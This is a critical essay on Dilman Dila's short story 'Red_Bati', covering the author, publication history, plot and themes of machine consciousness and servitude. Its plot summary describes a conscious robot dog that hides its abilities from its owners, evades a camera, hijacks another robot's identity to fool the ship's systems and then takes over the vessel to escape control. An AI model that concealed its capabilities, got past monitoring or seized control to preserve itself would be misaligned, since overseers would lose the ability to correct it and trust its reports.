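# "Red_Bati", Dilman Dila's short story about a discarded robot dog

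## The author, the publication and the plot

"Red_Bati" is a science fiction short story by the Ugandan writer and filmmaker Dilman Dila, first published in August 2020. Red_Bati is a robot dog who spent ten years looking after an old woman on her farm. After her death, an asteroid mining company buys him and refits him to dig rock. When an accident tears off his forearm, the crew leave him in a freezing storeroom aboard a spaceship. The company does not know that he is conscious and highly intelligent. His battery is running down, and the story follows his attempt to stay alive.

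### Dilman Dila

Dila was born in 1977 and grew up in the town of Tororo in eastern Uganda. His family lived on Bazaar Street, among neighbours of many cultures and nationalities, and he heard folktales from his parents and other children. He began writing at fifteen. After a degree in social sciences at Makerere University, he worked for human rights organisations and development agencies for eight years, which gave him material for his fiction and films. In an interview with the novelist Geoff Ryman for the online magazine Strange Horizons, he recalled visiting a village for one such organisation, where a man had broken his wife's back because she had not served him a fish. He also described growing up in a big family of mostly boys. He has a disability, and he spent much of his time at home doing chores that usually fell to girls.

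Dila had no chance to attend film school, so he taught himself to make films from online tutorials, forum advice and handbooks on screenwriting and directing. Some of the handbooks were his pay for short stories. He asked for books because a $25 cheque from an American publisher was hardly worth trying to cash in Uganda. He also attended several sessions of Maisha Film Lab, a training programme that the director Mira Nair founded, and made his short thriller *What Happened in Room 13* there. He then spent two years working on documentaries in Nepal. His first feature, *The Felistas Fable* (2013), about a woman under a curse that makes her stink, won four awards at the Uganda Film Festival. According to Wistreich (2025), in *Profile*, his production company has since made several series for the satellite broadcaster DStv.

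His success in fiction came more slowly. One American magazine rejected his story about winged people in an African forest at the start of colonial rule because it was "not African enough". By 2008 he had stopped writing fiction for a while and was gradually turning to film. He was then nominated for the Million Writers Award, a prize for stories published online, and he told Ryman that without the nomination he would probably have given up fiction altogether. He became known as a writer when he was shortlisted for the 2013 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. His first collection takes its title from the shortlisted story, which is about a man's last seconds of life.

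Dila's *A Killing in the Sun* (2014) contains ten stories, which he wrote between 2001 and 2013. They include ghost stories, murder mysteries and stories about alien refugees. In "The Leafy Man", killer mosquitoes wipe out a town, and a survivor cycles through it covered in orange leaves that repel the insects. Dila told Ryman that the real villain is the company behind the mosquitoes. "Red_Bati" appeared six years after the collection.

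This mixture is usually called speculative fiction, a term that covers science fiction, fantasy and horror. Publishers have also applied a narrower label to Dila, Africanfuturism, which the Nigerian-American novelist Nnedi Okorafor uses for science fiction centred on African cultures, histories and points of view. In 2020, the year "Red_Bati" came out, the literary site Brittle Paper included his story "Yad Madit" in an anthology called *Africanfuturism*. In 2023 Rosarium published his second collection, *Where Rivers Go to Die*, and billed him as an "emerging Africanfuturist writer/director".

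### Publication

"Red_Bati" first appeared in *Dominion: An Anthology of Speculative Fiction from Africa and the African Diaspora*, which Zelda Knight and the Nigerian writer Oghenechovwe Donald Ekpeki edited for the publisher Aurelia Leo. Knight explained the book's origin in an interview with Bhatia (2020). In July 2019 her family survived a house fire. While recovering, she came across the 1619 Project, a journalistic history of American slavery, and the Year of Return, the Ghanaian government's commemoration of the history of the slave trade. She wanted to contribute something as a publisher and brought in Ekpeki, whose fiction she had already printed. She first planned a book of alternate histories, with colonialism among the subjects, but the final call for submissions was wider, and the editors chose work that addressed the legacy and future of Africa and its diaspora. Ekpeki also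 wanted more places that would pay African writers.

There is good evidence that the story was new in 2020. In a review of *Dominion* for Tangent Online, a short-fiction review site, Victoria Silverwolf marks three of the anthology's twelve stories as reprints and does not review them. She reviews "Red Bati", spelled without the underscore, as a new story. FantLab's *Все издания произведения «Red_Bati»*, a list of the story's editions in a Russian database of fantastic literature, shows no earlier printing either.

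Two reprints followed. Ekpeki put the story last of the 29 in *The Year's Best African Speculative Fiction (2021)*. In 2022 the American editor Neil Clarke included it in the sixth volume of *The Best Science Fiction of the Year*, a selection of stories from 2020, and the list of contents on Goodreads credits *Dominion* as his source. Clarke's volume is probably why a Danish schoolbook, Forlaget Columbus' *The Future Is Written* (2024), dates the story to 2022. That is two years too late, since Locus' *2020 BSFA Shortlist* (2021) lists "Red_Bati" among the British Science Fiction Association's nominees for short fiction. The reprints seem to have left the wording more or less unchanged. From the Heart of Europe's *My BSFA votes*, a blog post by a voter for that award, quotes the third paragraph from *Dominion*, which differs from the schoolbook's version by a single colon.

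Dila could have written "Red_Bati" long before it was first printed, since he sometimes sends out unpublished work he wrote years earlier. When an editor asked him for a story set in the future, he supplied "Snake Blood", which came out of a novel he had drafted in 2007 or 2008. He told Ryman that he finds his old stories "even better than what I am writing now". The place of "Red_Bati" in the order of his publications is therefore weak evidence of how his ideas developed.

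### The plot

Dila begins in the storeroom, with the battery already beeping, and fills in the past through Red_Bati's memories. The earliest events take place on the farm.

Red_Bati was built as an ordinary robot pet that looked like a red basenji, a dog breed from central Africa. Akili wanted more than a pet for his grandmother. He installed a chip, Z-Kwa, that made the dog conscious and very intelligent, so that Granny could spend her last years as she pleased and stay out of a nursing home. Red_Bati cooked, cleaned and gardened for her, nursed her, and steadied her on her walks between two rows of trees that she called a forest.

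Akili also wrote code that makes Red_Bati want to talk to someone all the time. Red_Bati suspects that Akili also made him terrified of water and rust, although his steel body is waterproof. Granny loved to play in the rain and caught fevers from it, sometimes malaria, and a guide dog who refused to go out in the wet would have kept her indoors. Red_Bati could look for this code and rewrite it, but he leaves it alone because the fear makes him feel human.

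When Granny dies, Akili puts the dog up for sale with the rest of her property. Red_Bati expects to lose the chip and his memory, but Akili leaves the clearance to a cleaning firm and either forgets to mention Z-Kwa or does not care to. Red_Bati has nobody to talk to while he waits for a buyer, so he builds a hologram of Granny from the recordings he made of her over ten years. By the time he is on the spaceship, he has been talking to it on and off since he lost her.

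The buyer is Nyota Energy, an asteroid mining company that finds it cheaper to convert pets than to buy purpose-built mining robots. Its technicians give Red_Bati new software, a heat-retaining skin and x-ray vision, and rebuild his limbs and tongue for digging. They never look inside his ribcage, where the chip is. He takes care not to show what he can do, because mining companies stopped sending self-aware robots into space after one such crew, facing a tiny risk of not getting home, landed on an asteroid and refused to move until rescue came. These companies now send only dumbots, robots that cannot make vital decisions without human input.

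Red_Bati then loses a forearm in an accident. His efficiency falls to 80%, and the Captain tags him DISABLED. The crew cannot repair him on board, so they shut him down and clamp him to a shelf until the ship returns to Earth. The storeroom holds fuel pods at a constant −250 °C. Z-Kwa switches him back on, because a flat battery would kill him. His skin can keep out the cold only while it has power, and without that protection the cold will ruin the strips that hold his data. Dila rates the skin for temperatures "well below" −400 °C, which is impossible, since absolute zero is about −273 °C. The figure makes sense in Fahrenheit, where the storeroom would be at −418. The company could replace the strips cheaply, but he would lose his memories of Granny and everything else that distinguishes him from other dogs of his model.

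The story opens here, twelve hours after the accident. The hologram of Granny floats between the shelves, out of sight of the room's one camera, and turns transparent as the robot dog's power drops. A particle of ice drifts past without touching him, but his protective software goes on alert and uses a good deal of charge in a few seconds. His battery is now at 48%, enough for 16 hours and 43 minutes, and he will die when it reaches zero. He and the hologram argue about whether a robot can have a spirit, which also uses power. He apologises and switches her off, which gains him two hours.

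The clamps have plain bolts instead of electronic locks because nobody expected him to wake, and he pushes the bolts open with his tongue. The camera is harder to get past. If it picks him up, the ship will send service robots to take out his battery, so he needs to pass for a robot with a reason to be there. He checks the duty roster he received before the accident to see which robots will come to collect fuel. A dragon-horse is due within the hour and a tomcat in six hours, but he couldn't pass for either. In thirteen hours, the collector will be a basenji like him. He writes a program for stealing an identity and hibernates.

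Red_Bati hibernates, so he still has 35% power when he meets the other dog, enough for ten hours. If he had stayed awake with the hologram running, he would have had less than four hours left.

Red_Bati hides in a cell near the pod that the other basenji has come to fetch. The basenji sees him but raises no alarm, because it is a dumbot and ignores anything outside its task. Its jaw hangs open to imitate panting, a design popular with small boys, and Red_Bati wonders briefly about the child who owned it. He hopes the child only grew tired of the toy.

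Red_Bati has to take over the other robot dog's identity in the ninety seconds the pod needs to slide into the transport tube. He waits for the other dog to turn its back. With his x-ray vision he reads the serial number on its processor and the network address on its communications chip, both just below the backbone, and two seconds later his program is ready. He then fires a laser at its left ear, which is its antenna, as he switches on his own receiver. The ship loses contact with both dogs for a thousandth of a second, too briefly to register as strange. After that, the ship takes Red_Bati for the other basenji. Two of the tools that got him this far, the rock-digging tongue and the x-ray eyes, came from Nyota Energy.

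The theft is the first step in a larger plan. Beeman, reviewing *The Year's Best African Speculative Fiction (2021)*, reports that Red_Bati wants to take over the vessel and sets about it, and Silverwolf writes that his plan for survival "will change everything for the other robots aboard". According to the study questions Jesper Kaalund wrote for Forlaget Columbus, the hijacking succeeds, and Red_Bati heads for the asteroid belt to start a new life and build more of his own kind, robots who will be adults from birth. He wonders what sort of life they will have. The mango forest from Granny's farm returns in the closing pages, and the story ends with him considering whether to write new code.

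## What the text says about machine feeling and servitude

Dila calls Red_Bati "he" from the first paragraph. A critic in SF Magazines' *The Best Science Fiction of the Year #6* thought the word referred to a third character in the scene, because "a 'he' doesn't normally have batteries". Dila calls another robot dog of the same breed, found in the storeroom, "it". He thus treats Red_Bati as a person before Red_Bati and the hologram of Granny start arguing about whether he is one. The pronouns aren't neutral evidence, though, because Dila stays close to Red_Bati's point of view and often gives his opinions without marking them as opinions. The hologram soon disputes one of these, "He was a human trapped in a pet robot".

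### The argument about spirits

The argument begins with a joke. Red_Bati is afraid of dying, and the hologram tells him that a true dog his age would be wishing for death. He thinks of himself as human, and when she tells him that he is not "a human in a dog's body", he says he is. She says that humans have spirits and he doesn't. He insists that he has one, and when she says he can't, he asks why not, since he is aware of himself. She doesn't dispute his awareness, but she doesn't think it is enough. When he presses her for a reason, she says he is "not a natural-born".

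Red_Bati leaves the rest of his case unspoken because the hologram is using up his battery. He wants to remind her that he has a phobia, which he thinks of as a human thing. (Dila writes "agoraphobia" here, probably a slip for "aquaphobia", the word he used earlier, since the fear Red_Bati has described is of water.) He also wants to tell her that he got his consciousness from a chip and code, "just as humans did from their hearts, and brains", and that he has an instinct for self-preservation, like "any other living thing with a spirit".

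The comparison with hearts and brains is the best of these arguments. The hologram objects to Red_Bati's origin, and he can reply that human minds have a physical source too. If a physical source ruled out a spirit, humans would have none. To keep her position, she would have to explain what being born provides that being built does not, but he switches her off before she has to. Still, the comparison only removes an objection and gives no positive reason to think that he has a spirit.

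Self-preservation is a much weaker argument. Red_Bati assumes what he is supposed to prove when he calls himself one more "living thing with a spirit". A real basenji also tries to stay alive, so the instinct would show at most that he has whatever a dog has, and he wants to be more than a dog.

The question is difficult partly because Red_Bati and the hologram conflate several claims. Dila treats Red_Bati's consciousness as a fact about the chip, and the hologram doesn't dispute it. Whether he is also human or has a spirit depends on what those words mean. Neither character says what a spirit does, so neither can point to anything in his behaviour that would show whether he has one.

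Red_Bati made the hologram he is arguing with out of his own recordings, and he runs it on his own battery. "Technically, he was talking to himself," Dila writes, and the dialogue supports this, because the hologram answers things that Red_Bati hasn't said aloud. When he thinks of himself as left to die in the cold, she says, "You won't die." When he thinks about losing his data, which would be death, she says that it wouldn't be a bad thing. Her remark about a human in a dog's body also answers a thought. She even stays behind the shelves, out of sight of the camera, although the camera is a problem only for him.

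The objection about spirits is probably Red_Bati's own doubt, in the voice of the person he was closest to. Alternatively, the living Granny may have held these views and the hologram may be repeating what he recorded, though Dila doesn't say that she ever told him he lacked a spirit. Or Red_Bati may just want conversation, and a partner who agreed with him about everything wouldn't provide much of it. In its study questions, Forlaget Columbus asks students whether the hologram is part of Red_Bati or a separate character. Her replies to his thoughts suggest that she is part of him. If so, she can't be an outside judge of what he is, but his ability to doubt his own account of himself makes him look more like the person he says he is.

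By the end of the story, Red_Bati "could not be sure anymore if it was all code," and Dila adds that humans, after all, imagined spirits into existence. This could mean that spirits are imaginary, in which case humans lack them too and the hologram has been holding him to a standard that nobody meets. Or it could mean that imagining a spirit brings it into existence, in which case a robot who has imagined his dead owner talking to him may already have made one. Neither thought persuades the hologram, who calls him a "metallic dog" a few lines later.

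### The feelings that Akili wrote

Red_Bati constantly wants conversation, and Dila states as a fact that Akili wrote the code for this want. When he has nobody to talk to, Red_Bati doesn't get lonely, or at least not in the way Granny did when she hugged him and cried. But the want is strong enough that he keeps the hologram running for a while, even though he knows he has to save power. The want has also outlasted its purpose, since Akili added it for his grandmother's benefit and she is dead.

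The fear of rust takes up more of his day. On the farm he stepped around puddles, blow-dried his kennel every hour and kept the heater at full strength to prevent dew. In the storeroom he jerks at a particle of ice ten metres away, then tells the hologram, "I'm not worried about the ice." Red_Bati is only guessing that this fear is linked to Akili. He thinks it "very likely", but he has never searched his code to find out.

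Red_Bati loves the fear because "it made him feel human." He has a point, since plenty of people have fears they know are silly. But most of them can't delete the fear, and Red_Bati believes he can. Keeping it by choice makes his phobia look a little like a costume. One could equally say that the choice makes it his, because even if Akili put the fear there, Red_Bati has thought about it, called it stupid and decided to keep it.

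Red_Bati's fear of rust wasn't always harmless. When Granny hugged him, her tears dripped onto his steel body and he flinched. If Akili did write that fear into him, he built a lonely old woman a companion who would shrink from her when she cried.

Dila describes Red_Bati's fear partly as an emotion and partly as a running program, white-cell.sys, presumably named after the white blood cells that fight infection. The program wakes when the ice comes near. Once the ice has drifted off, Red_Bati relaxes. Dila explains that flesh and muscles would have made the change visible, but in a robot the program goes back to sleep and the red light leaves his eyes. He seems to mean that this is what relief looks like in a robot's body, not a substitute for it. Elsewhere he is more guarded and only makes a comparison, as when Red_Bati jerks "like a person awaking from a bad sleep".

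Red_Bati doesn't feel empathy "the way Granny felt". Granny felt so terrible about dead ants that she buried them. The phrase leaves room for some other kind of empathy, just as Dila leaves room for another kind of loneliness. When Red_Bati looks at the second basenji and wonders about its former owner, he hopes the child is alive. He knows that Granny thought a dead child more horrible than a dead ant, and he "wanted to feel as she might have felt", but he has to work out from her example what that feeling would be. Dila mentions no code behind this wish, which seems to come from ten years of living with Granny. Of all Red_Bati's feelings, the wish to share her empathy therefore looks most like his own.

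Red_Bati's fear of rust may count for less than a human fear because somebody wrote it. The fear is unfounded, since his steel is waterproof, and a few changes to his code would remove it. If his guess is right, Akili gave it to him to control where someone else went. But humans don't choose their fears either, and many human fears are no better informed. Red_Bati's feelings also affect his behavior, making him flinch and spend power that he needs to stay alive.

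Whether a feeling is felt doesn't seem to depend on who wrote it. If Akili had written the fear and Red_Bati's steel could rust, nobody would call the fear fake. The authorship matters instead because Akili wrote these feelings to make Red_Bati useful.

### Red_Bati as property

Akili meant Red_Bati to do housework and nursing, and also to be Granny's doctor, personal assistant, playmate and friend, "and even a lover if she had wanted". The last phrase mentions her wishes but not his. Akili listed friendship as a duty alongside cleaning, even though he was given a mind because some of these roles need one.

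Dila doesn't portray the farm as cruel. Granny hugged Red_Bati even though she complained that he was too hard, and he resurrected her when he could have built any companion he liked. He may have loved her, and he may also have had little choice about it, because Akili designed him to want company and Granny was the company he had for ten years. Dila gives no sign that Red_Bati sees a conflict between loving her and having little choice.

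Her death completely changes Red_Bati's life, though not his legal position. Akili puts him up for sale with her "property and memorabilia", and he is arguably both, since he holds ten years of recordings of her. Nobody in the chain of sale decides to sell a conscious being. The cleaning firm and Nyota Energy think they are dealing with a robot pet. Akili knows he is more than that, which makes his carelessness about the chip the worst thing any human does to Red_Bati in these scenes. That carelessness also saves Red_Bati, because a more careful seller might have removed the chip.

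Dila doesn't explain why pets cost Nyota Energy less than mining robots, but second-hand companions are presumably cheap once the people who loved them have died or grown up. The robots on the fuel roster all seem to be former pets. Everything that made Red_Bati valuable to Granny is worthless to the company, which pays only for the body.

The accident shows how the company values Red_Bati's body. He can still work at 80% efficiency, but the Captain tags him DISABLED and sends him to storage. The storeroom is called Folder-5359, as if the crew were filing him. The underscore in his name also appears in "service_bots", the word for the ship's maintenance machines. Dila follows this office language with the language of burial: "Entombed alive. Left to die a cold death."

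As far as the crew know, they have switched off an ordinary machine. If the cold ruins its data strips, someone will fit new ones. A reviewer for the magazine Omenana describes Red_Bati as trying to avoid "being scrapped for parts", but in Dila's story the crew only mean to store him until the ship reaches Earth.

The crew don't know what Red_Bati is because he has hidden it from everyone since Granny died. He has had good reason to hide it. Dila writes that if Nyota's technicians had found the chip, "they would have removed it". Red_Bati loses his mind either way, to a technician if he tells the truth or to the cold if he stays quiet. His deception is mild, as he only lets people believe what they already believe about a robot dog. But it weakens the charge of cruelty against the crew, who never had a chance to treat him as a person. It is doubtful that they would have taken that chance,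 given how the industry treated the last robots who could think for themselves.

### The crew who refused to move

Those robots were the crew who landed on an asteroid and waited for rescue after minor engine trouble cut their chance of returning safely to Earth to 99%. The mining companies then switched to dumbots to avoid more "needless losses".

The robots stopped work because they thought it too dangerous, which in a human crew would be a safety strike. They hurt nobody and didn't try to keep the ship. Dila tells this in a couple of sentences, mostly from the companies' side, where the robots look absurdly timid. Their fear of a one-in-a-hundred chance of being lost is less absurd given that they have to keep flying, since a robot who took that risk on every trip would have only an even chance of surviving 69 trips.

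The company and the robots also stood to lose different things. The company paid for the rescue and the ship's idle time, and if the ship had been lost, it would have paid for a new ship and new robots. The robots would have lost everything, and no replacement would have made up for it. A one per cent risk can therefore be worth taking for the company but not for the robots. The companies dealt with this disagreement by using only robots who were unable to disagree.

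The companies wanted to make sure that no crew could hold up a ship again, but in doing so they made it much easier for one hidden robot to take one over. The second basenji sees Red_Bati out of his clamps and does nothing, because a dumbot assumes that the ship has everything under control. A robot with some interest in its own survival might have raised the alarm. The plain bolts on his clamps reflect the same confidence that nothing in the storeroom will act on its own.

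### What the escape costs another dog

Red_Bati secures his own safety by depriving the second basenji of its place on the ship. After the laser shot, the other dog is for the moment in roughly the same situation as Red_Bati at the start of the story, in a freezing room with nobody looking for it.

By Red_Bati's own reasoning, damaging the dumbot may not matter much. He bases his claim to a spirit on self-awareness, which dumbots lack, and the companies chose them for that reason. On that view, he has damaged equipment belonging to a company that was about to let him freeze. He had hours to live and no safe way to ask for help, and most readers would forgive a human prisoner for doing worse in that position.

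But this is harder to accept because, just before he shoots the other dog in the ear, Red_Bati looks at it and feels concern for the child who used to own it but none for the dog. Granny buried ants, and the story doesn't suggest that she first asked whether they were self-aware. If Red_Bati wants to feel as she did, he could start by caring about a machine that can't defend itself.

The other dog is also very nearly the same as Red_Bati, who was an ordinary robot pet until Akili installed the chip. He thinks that becoming "just another red basenji dog" again would be death. That could be a reason to think the other dog isn't conscious, but it could also have been a reason for him to sympathize with it. He looks through its back with x-ray eyes for the numbers he needs, and shows about as little interest in it as Nyota Energy showed in him.

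In *"Red_Bati" by Dilman Dila*, the reviewer Sara L. Uckelman says she hoped until the end that Red_Bati would prove to be "a Good Dog", and she leaves readers to judge whether he does. If a good dog is an obedient one, he fails when he opens the clamps, though it is hard to blame him for that. Granny's kindness to ants is a fairer standard, and he fails to meet that too, though at least he knows it.

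### Purpose or survival

The robot "faces an existential crisis", according to the publisher's summary of the story, which Dan's *Dominion Anthology* reprints above a review of the book. In a StoryGraph review of the anthology, the reader cathepsut describes this crisis as questions about whether he is a human inside a pet robot, whether he has a spirit, and what his purpose is.

Red_Bati and the hologram argue about whether he is human and whether he has a spirit, but he shows no sign of a crisis about his nature. He is sure that he is human, and any doubt comes from the hologram. Up to the theft of the other dog's identity, he never asks what he is for. "Existential" fits these scenes best in its literal sense, because he is about to stop existing. He thinks about percentages of charge, hours of battery life and which robot will come through the door. When the argument about spirits gets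 in the way, he ends it to gain two hours.

Red_Bati also doesn't seem to be looking for freedom at this point. He lets his new owners take charge and goes along with the refit and the digging as long as they don't find the chip. He disobeys when obedience would kill him. The blogger garik16 (2020), in *SciFi/Fantasy Anthology Review*, describes a robot who decides to act for himself when his beloved owner dies and new ones try to take charge, which places the start of the rebellion too early.

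Immediate survival doesn't explain why he takes the ship, since with the other basenji's identity he could presumably have recharged and gone back to mining. One explanation is that he has to escape his owners to survive in the long run, because his hidden chip is never safe in a body somebody else owns. Another accident might put him back on a shelf, or a repair might expose him.

Even that wouldn't require him to build more robots, but his desire for conversation may matter here too. In the storeroom Red_Bati has nobody to talk to but a projection of his own, and robots like him would be company. If that is part of his motive, code that Akili wrote for one old woman ends up helping to found a colony.

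Red_Bati wonders about the purpose of the robots he plans to print, asking, "What life would his kind have?" Dila writes that they "would be fully functional adults at birth". With the word "birth", Dila quietly answers the hologram, who denied that Red_Bati had a spirit because he wasn't natural-born. But a mining company would also want robots that are ready to work on their first day. Somebody will have to write their code, too, and Red_Bati will have to decide whether they should long for conversation or fear water that can't hurt them. They will have no more say in this than he had.

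## The African setting, and what Dila has said and written about machines and spirits

Red_Bati spends the story on a spaceship, but the memories he is trying to save come from Granny's farm. The names and the steel suggest East Africa, though the farm's mango trees and malaria would fit India just as well.

In Swahili, *akili* means mind or intelligence, which suits the grandson who gives a robot dog a mind. *Nyota* means star, so Nyota Energy is Star Energy. *Bati* means tin, or a sheet of the corrugated iron used for roofs all over East Africa. If Dila had this sense in mind, the robot's name means something like "Red Tin", which suits his terror of rust. In Vector's *An interview with Dilman Dila* (2019), Dila recalls that at about twelve he used to picture a ninja running over the "rusty iron-sheet roofs" of Tororo. He doesn't explain the robot's name, though, and "red" is also just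 the colour of the model. The basenji is an odd choice of breed for a robot who always wants to talk, because it is famous for not barking.

Dila names no country in the farm scenes. Forlaget Columbus asks students what role "Uganda in particular" plays in the story. Uganda fits the author's background, but the Swahili names would fit Kenya or Tanzania at least as well. Dila told Vector that Swahili unites people in those two countries and that Uganda has no such language. Still, he also uses Swahili in other settings. In "Yat Madit", his story in Wole Talabi's anthology *Africanfuturism* (2020), which is set in a country that closely resembles Uganda, a former president greets his daughter with "Jambo" and continues in Luo.

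Dila doesn't translate any of these words or explain who the Haya are. Okorafor, whose definition of Africanfuturism opens Talabi's anthology, writes that the genre's "default is non-western", and "Red_Bati" fits that description in details such as the mining company's name and the robot's breed.

The malaria is a more pointed detail, because companies in this future mine asteroids and a grandson can make a robot conscious, yet an old woman still gets malaria from an afternoon in the rain. Dila knows the disease well. He told Ryman in the Strange Horizons interview that around 2003 he was falling ill every month or even every week, until a doctor refused to give him more medicine in case he became resistant to it. He started reading about malaria and concluded that it had become a business in which clinics sell drugs to people who may not have it. He complained to Vector that governments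 look abroad for ways to control mosquitoes and ignore *lothiru*, a plant that people in Karamoja, in north-eastern Uganda, use to keep them out of the house all night. These grievances may be part of why Dila gave Granny malaria, but it also matters to the plot, as the likely reason the robot fears water.

### Haya steel

Red_Bati's body is made of "high-grade stainless Haya steel". The Haya live on the western shore of Lake Victoria, in north-western Tanzania. According to Time's *Africa's Ancient Steelmakers*, the anthropologist Peter Schmidt and the metallurgist Donald Avery reported in the journal *Science* that the Haya made medium-carbon steel as long as 2,000 years ago.

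The method depended on heat. According to the University of Houston, the smelters roasted the ore, mixed it with charcoal and packed it above a layer of charred reeds. Eight men sat around the base of the furnace and used hand bellows to pump air through clay pipes in the fire. The air was already hot when it reached the charcoal, so the furnace burned hotter than any in Europe before modern times. Early in the twentieth century, cheap European steel put the Haya smelters out of business. When Schmidt wanted to see a furnace at work, he had to ask old men to reconstruct the method from childhood memories, which took them five attempts.

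The physical evidence for smelting in the area is also old. Craddock and colleagues (2007), in *Early Iron Working in East Africa*, describe furnaces in Buhaya, the Haya country, from the first part of the first millennium AD. Some have a small hole, about ten centimetres across, in the middle of the pit floor. The paper mentions these holes when discussing ritual, and contrasts the Buhaya furnaces with those of the same culture in Rwanda and Burundi, which show no sign of it. Schmidt and Mapunda (1997), in *Ideology and the Archaeological Record in Africa*, connect features of old African furnaces with the rituals and beliefs of the people who worked them. Some African smelters, then, probably didn't see their craft as separate from their dealings with spirits.

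Dila had heard of this steel before he published "Red_Bati". He told Ryman that northern Tanzania was said to have made steel "two thousand years before Europeans could". He has probably misremembered the claim, turning 2,000 years ago into 2,000 years before Europe. European smiths had some steel in Roman times, and it was the furnace that Schmidt and Avery found so advanced. Time magazine puts the Haya lead at centuries. But Dila was more interested in what people had made out of all this steel, and why nobody could find the tools now. He said he puts "fragments" of lost knowledge like this into his fiction.

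Haya steel in "Red_Bati" looks like one of those fragments. The old Haya steel wasn't stainless, so Dila has imagined the craft developing further, and the robot dog is a kind of answer to his question about what the steel was for. He doesn't explain whether the Haya industry survived in the story's world or somebody revived it.

Dila told Vector that he wanted to imagine what would have happened without colonialism. In some of the worlds he had planned, Africans and Europeans meet without violence and learn from each other. A world where Haya steelmakers never lost their trade to imports would fit that wish. But he also said he had not yet written a story set in such a world, and a revival of Haya steelmaking after colonialism would explain the steel just as well.

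Red_Bati has a body of first-rate African steel and can't stop worrying that it will rust, but the robot suspects Akili's code, not the Haya. This counts against reading the phobia as a joke about confidence, though one could connect it to Dila's remark to Vector that colonialism has taught Africans to see their own sciences as "primitive, and backward, and evil".

### Spirits beside technology

Dila told Vector that in Africa, spirits exist beside technology. Some healers have Twitter accounts and do divination over tweets. He had been to shrines where laptops and a television stood among cowrie shells and skins, and he saw one healer use mobile phone parts and coins in her divination. She explained that the spirits tell her what to use. He finds it exciting when African science fiction mixes spirits and technology in the same way.

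He also wants systems of knowledge to merge. He said that local inventions can't work "as islands" and that people have always prospered by borrowing from each other. He complains that under colonialism, European knowledge replaced African knowledge when the two could have mixed. His favourite example is binary code, the ones and zeros of digital computers. He follows the mathematician Ron Eglash, who traces it to a system of divination that travelled from West Africa to Europe.

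In *The Great Science in African Divination Systems is not Science Fiction*, Dila looks for something similar in northern Uganda, where diviners throw a pair of shoes and read the pattern in which they land. The right shoe stands for the person with the question, and the left for whatever is causing the trouble. Dila compares them to a 1 and a 0. Elders described thirteen patterns to him, and he found forty-three in an old book. He asks whether such patterns could become a programming language. Two labelled shoes are far from a programming language, but if Eglash is right about the history, computer code descends partly from a way of consulting spirits.

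Dila doesn't mention "Red_Bati" in the essay or in either interview, so any connection between the story and the argument about spirits is an inference. The most direct connection is to the hologram's objection that Red_Bati is not natural-born. In the essay, Dila describes a kind of divination in which a spirit possesses an object, often a horn, which can then walk, talk and deal with people as if it were an animal. On this view, an object doesn't have to be born to have a spirit in it.

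This would give Red_Bati only part of what he wants, because the spirit in the horn comes from outside and runs errands for the diviner, usually nasty ones, while Red_Bati wants a spirit of his own. Dila calls this the evil kind of divination and says it doesn't inspire him, though he finds it entertaining. He used it in his short film *Kifaro*, named after a spirit that people send to kill or cause illness. In the film, the spirit is a drone, as Dila explains in *Sci-fi Short Film*.

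In the essay, Dila writes that the good spirits are ancestors whom people honour and pray to. The hologram of Granny tells Red_Bati that he has no spirit, but by this description she is the closest thing to a spirit in the scene. She is a dead elder whom he has called up, and he turns to her when he is in trouble. When she becomes transparent, Dila compares her to a blue ghost in a painting that Akili's mother made to illustrate a favourite family story.

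Dila's views don't settle the argument, partly because they are in tension. He told Vector that spirits exist, and if they do, a robot might have everything that the Z-Kwa chip provides and still lack a spirit. Elsewhere he treats talk of spirits as hiding science that outsiders have failed to recognise. His example in the essay is a group of Kenyan rainmakers who watch ants, bees, frogs and leaves, and credit their forecasts to spirits. When scientists compared their forecasts with the meteorological department's over two seasons, both were fairly accurate. Dila asks whether the rainmakers aren't scientists too. Similarly, the heroine of his short novel *The Thing in Her Dream*, which he described to Ryman, discovers that what she took for magic is a branch of physics or mathematics.

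If spirits are like the rainmakers' spirits, then Red_Bati lacks nothing by being made of code, because the word "spirit" never referred to an extra ingredient. Late in the story, he thinks that humans imagined spirits into existence, which seems closer to this view than to what the healer with the phone parts believes.

### Dila's other machines

Dila's "Safari Nyota" (2018) also takes place on a damaged spaceship. The ship is carrying a sleeping crew to a distant planet when something knocks it off course, and a droid has to decide whether and how to save them, something no dumbot could do. Rachel Cordasco's review in Strange Horizons mentions android doubles of people, "womb-tombs" and complicated questions of identity. Dila planned the story as prose, a web series, a video game and a graphic novel, each with a slightly different plot. Neither Dila in the Vector interview nor Cordasco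 suggests that it shares a world with "Red_Bati". The name Nyota Energy in "Red_Bati" is weak evidence of a link, because *nyota* is an ordinary word for a star.

In Dila's story "Yat Madit", a conscious artificial intelligence of the same name helps nearly eight thousand local leaders run a country together, like elders talking under a tree. It teaches itself, uses a language that nobody understands, and runs on every citizen's phone or computer. It has no need to hide that it is conscious. People trust it because they can't manipulate it, whereas the mining companies in "Red_Bati" fear robots that think for themselves. Nobody in the scenes between the former president and his daughter Amaro asks whether Yat Madit has a spirit. Alexander Buckley, reviewing the anthology for Vector, finds the AI more interesting than the family story around it.

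The family story is closer to "Red_Bati". Amaro grew up without her father, who went to prison before her first birthday, and she built an imaginary friend out of her mother's stories and sixteen short phone videos of him. Red_Bati built his Granny in much the same way, from ten years of recordings. Amaro then meets the real man, who is thin and beardless and wants her help to win an election, whereas Red_Bati will never have to compare his Granny with the real one.

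Of Dila's other stories, "The Blue House" (2022) is the most similar to "Red_Bati". It opens an anthology by Knight, Ekpeki and Sheree Renée Thomas. Its protagonist, Cana-B70, is an android who used to be human and, according to Strange Horizons' review of the anthology, slowly begins to remember that life. She travels alone through a ruined landscape, sending repair requests to a garage that never answers. In the extract published by Macmillan, she finds a strange program in her head, Organic.sys, which died fifty years ago and now sends thoughts to her "like a ghost whispering to a child". Like the hologram of Granny, this ghost takes a lot of resources to run, and it overheats her last working processor and shuts her down.

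Red_Bati is a machine who insists that he is human. Dila reverses this with Cana-B70, who was born human and has mostly forgotten it. When Organic.sys wonders whether it is still alive, Cana-B70 can't understand the question, because she thinks she is obviously alive. She can smell the cold, she fears dying alone, and she wants to repair her body. Her human birth ought to count for a great deal by the hologram's standard, but she doesn't need it to consider herself alive. Dila also returns to the link between rust and tears. Granny's tears made Red_Bati think of rust, and in a nightmare Cana-B70 sees a girl with no face, only a metal ball with two holes that leak rust like tears.

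In "The Blue House," Cana-B70 also finds cave paintings of a war between androids and people too poor to become androids. The artists painted faces on the androids but not on the humans. Red_Bati's troubles come from being somebody's property, while in "The Blue House" the rich could buy machine bodies for themselves.

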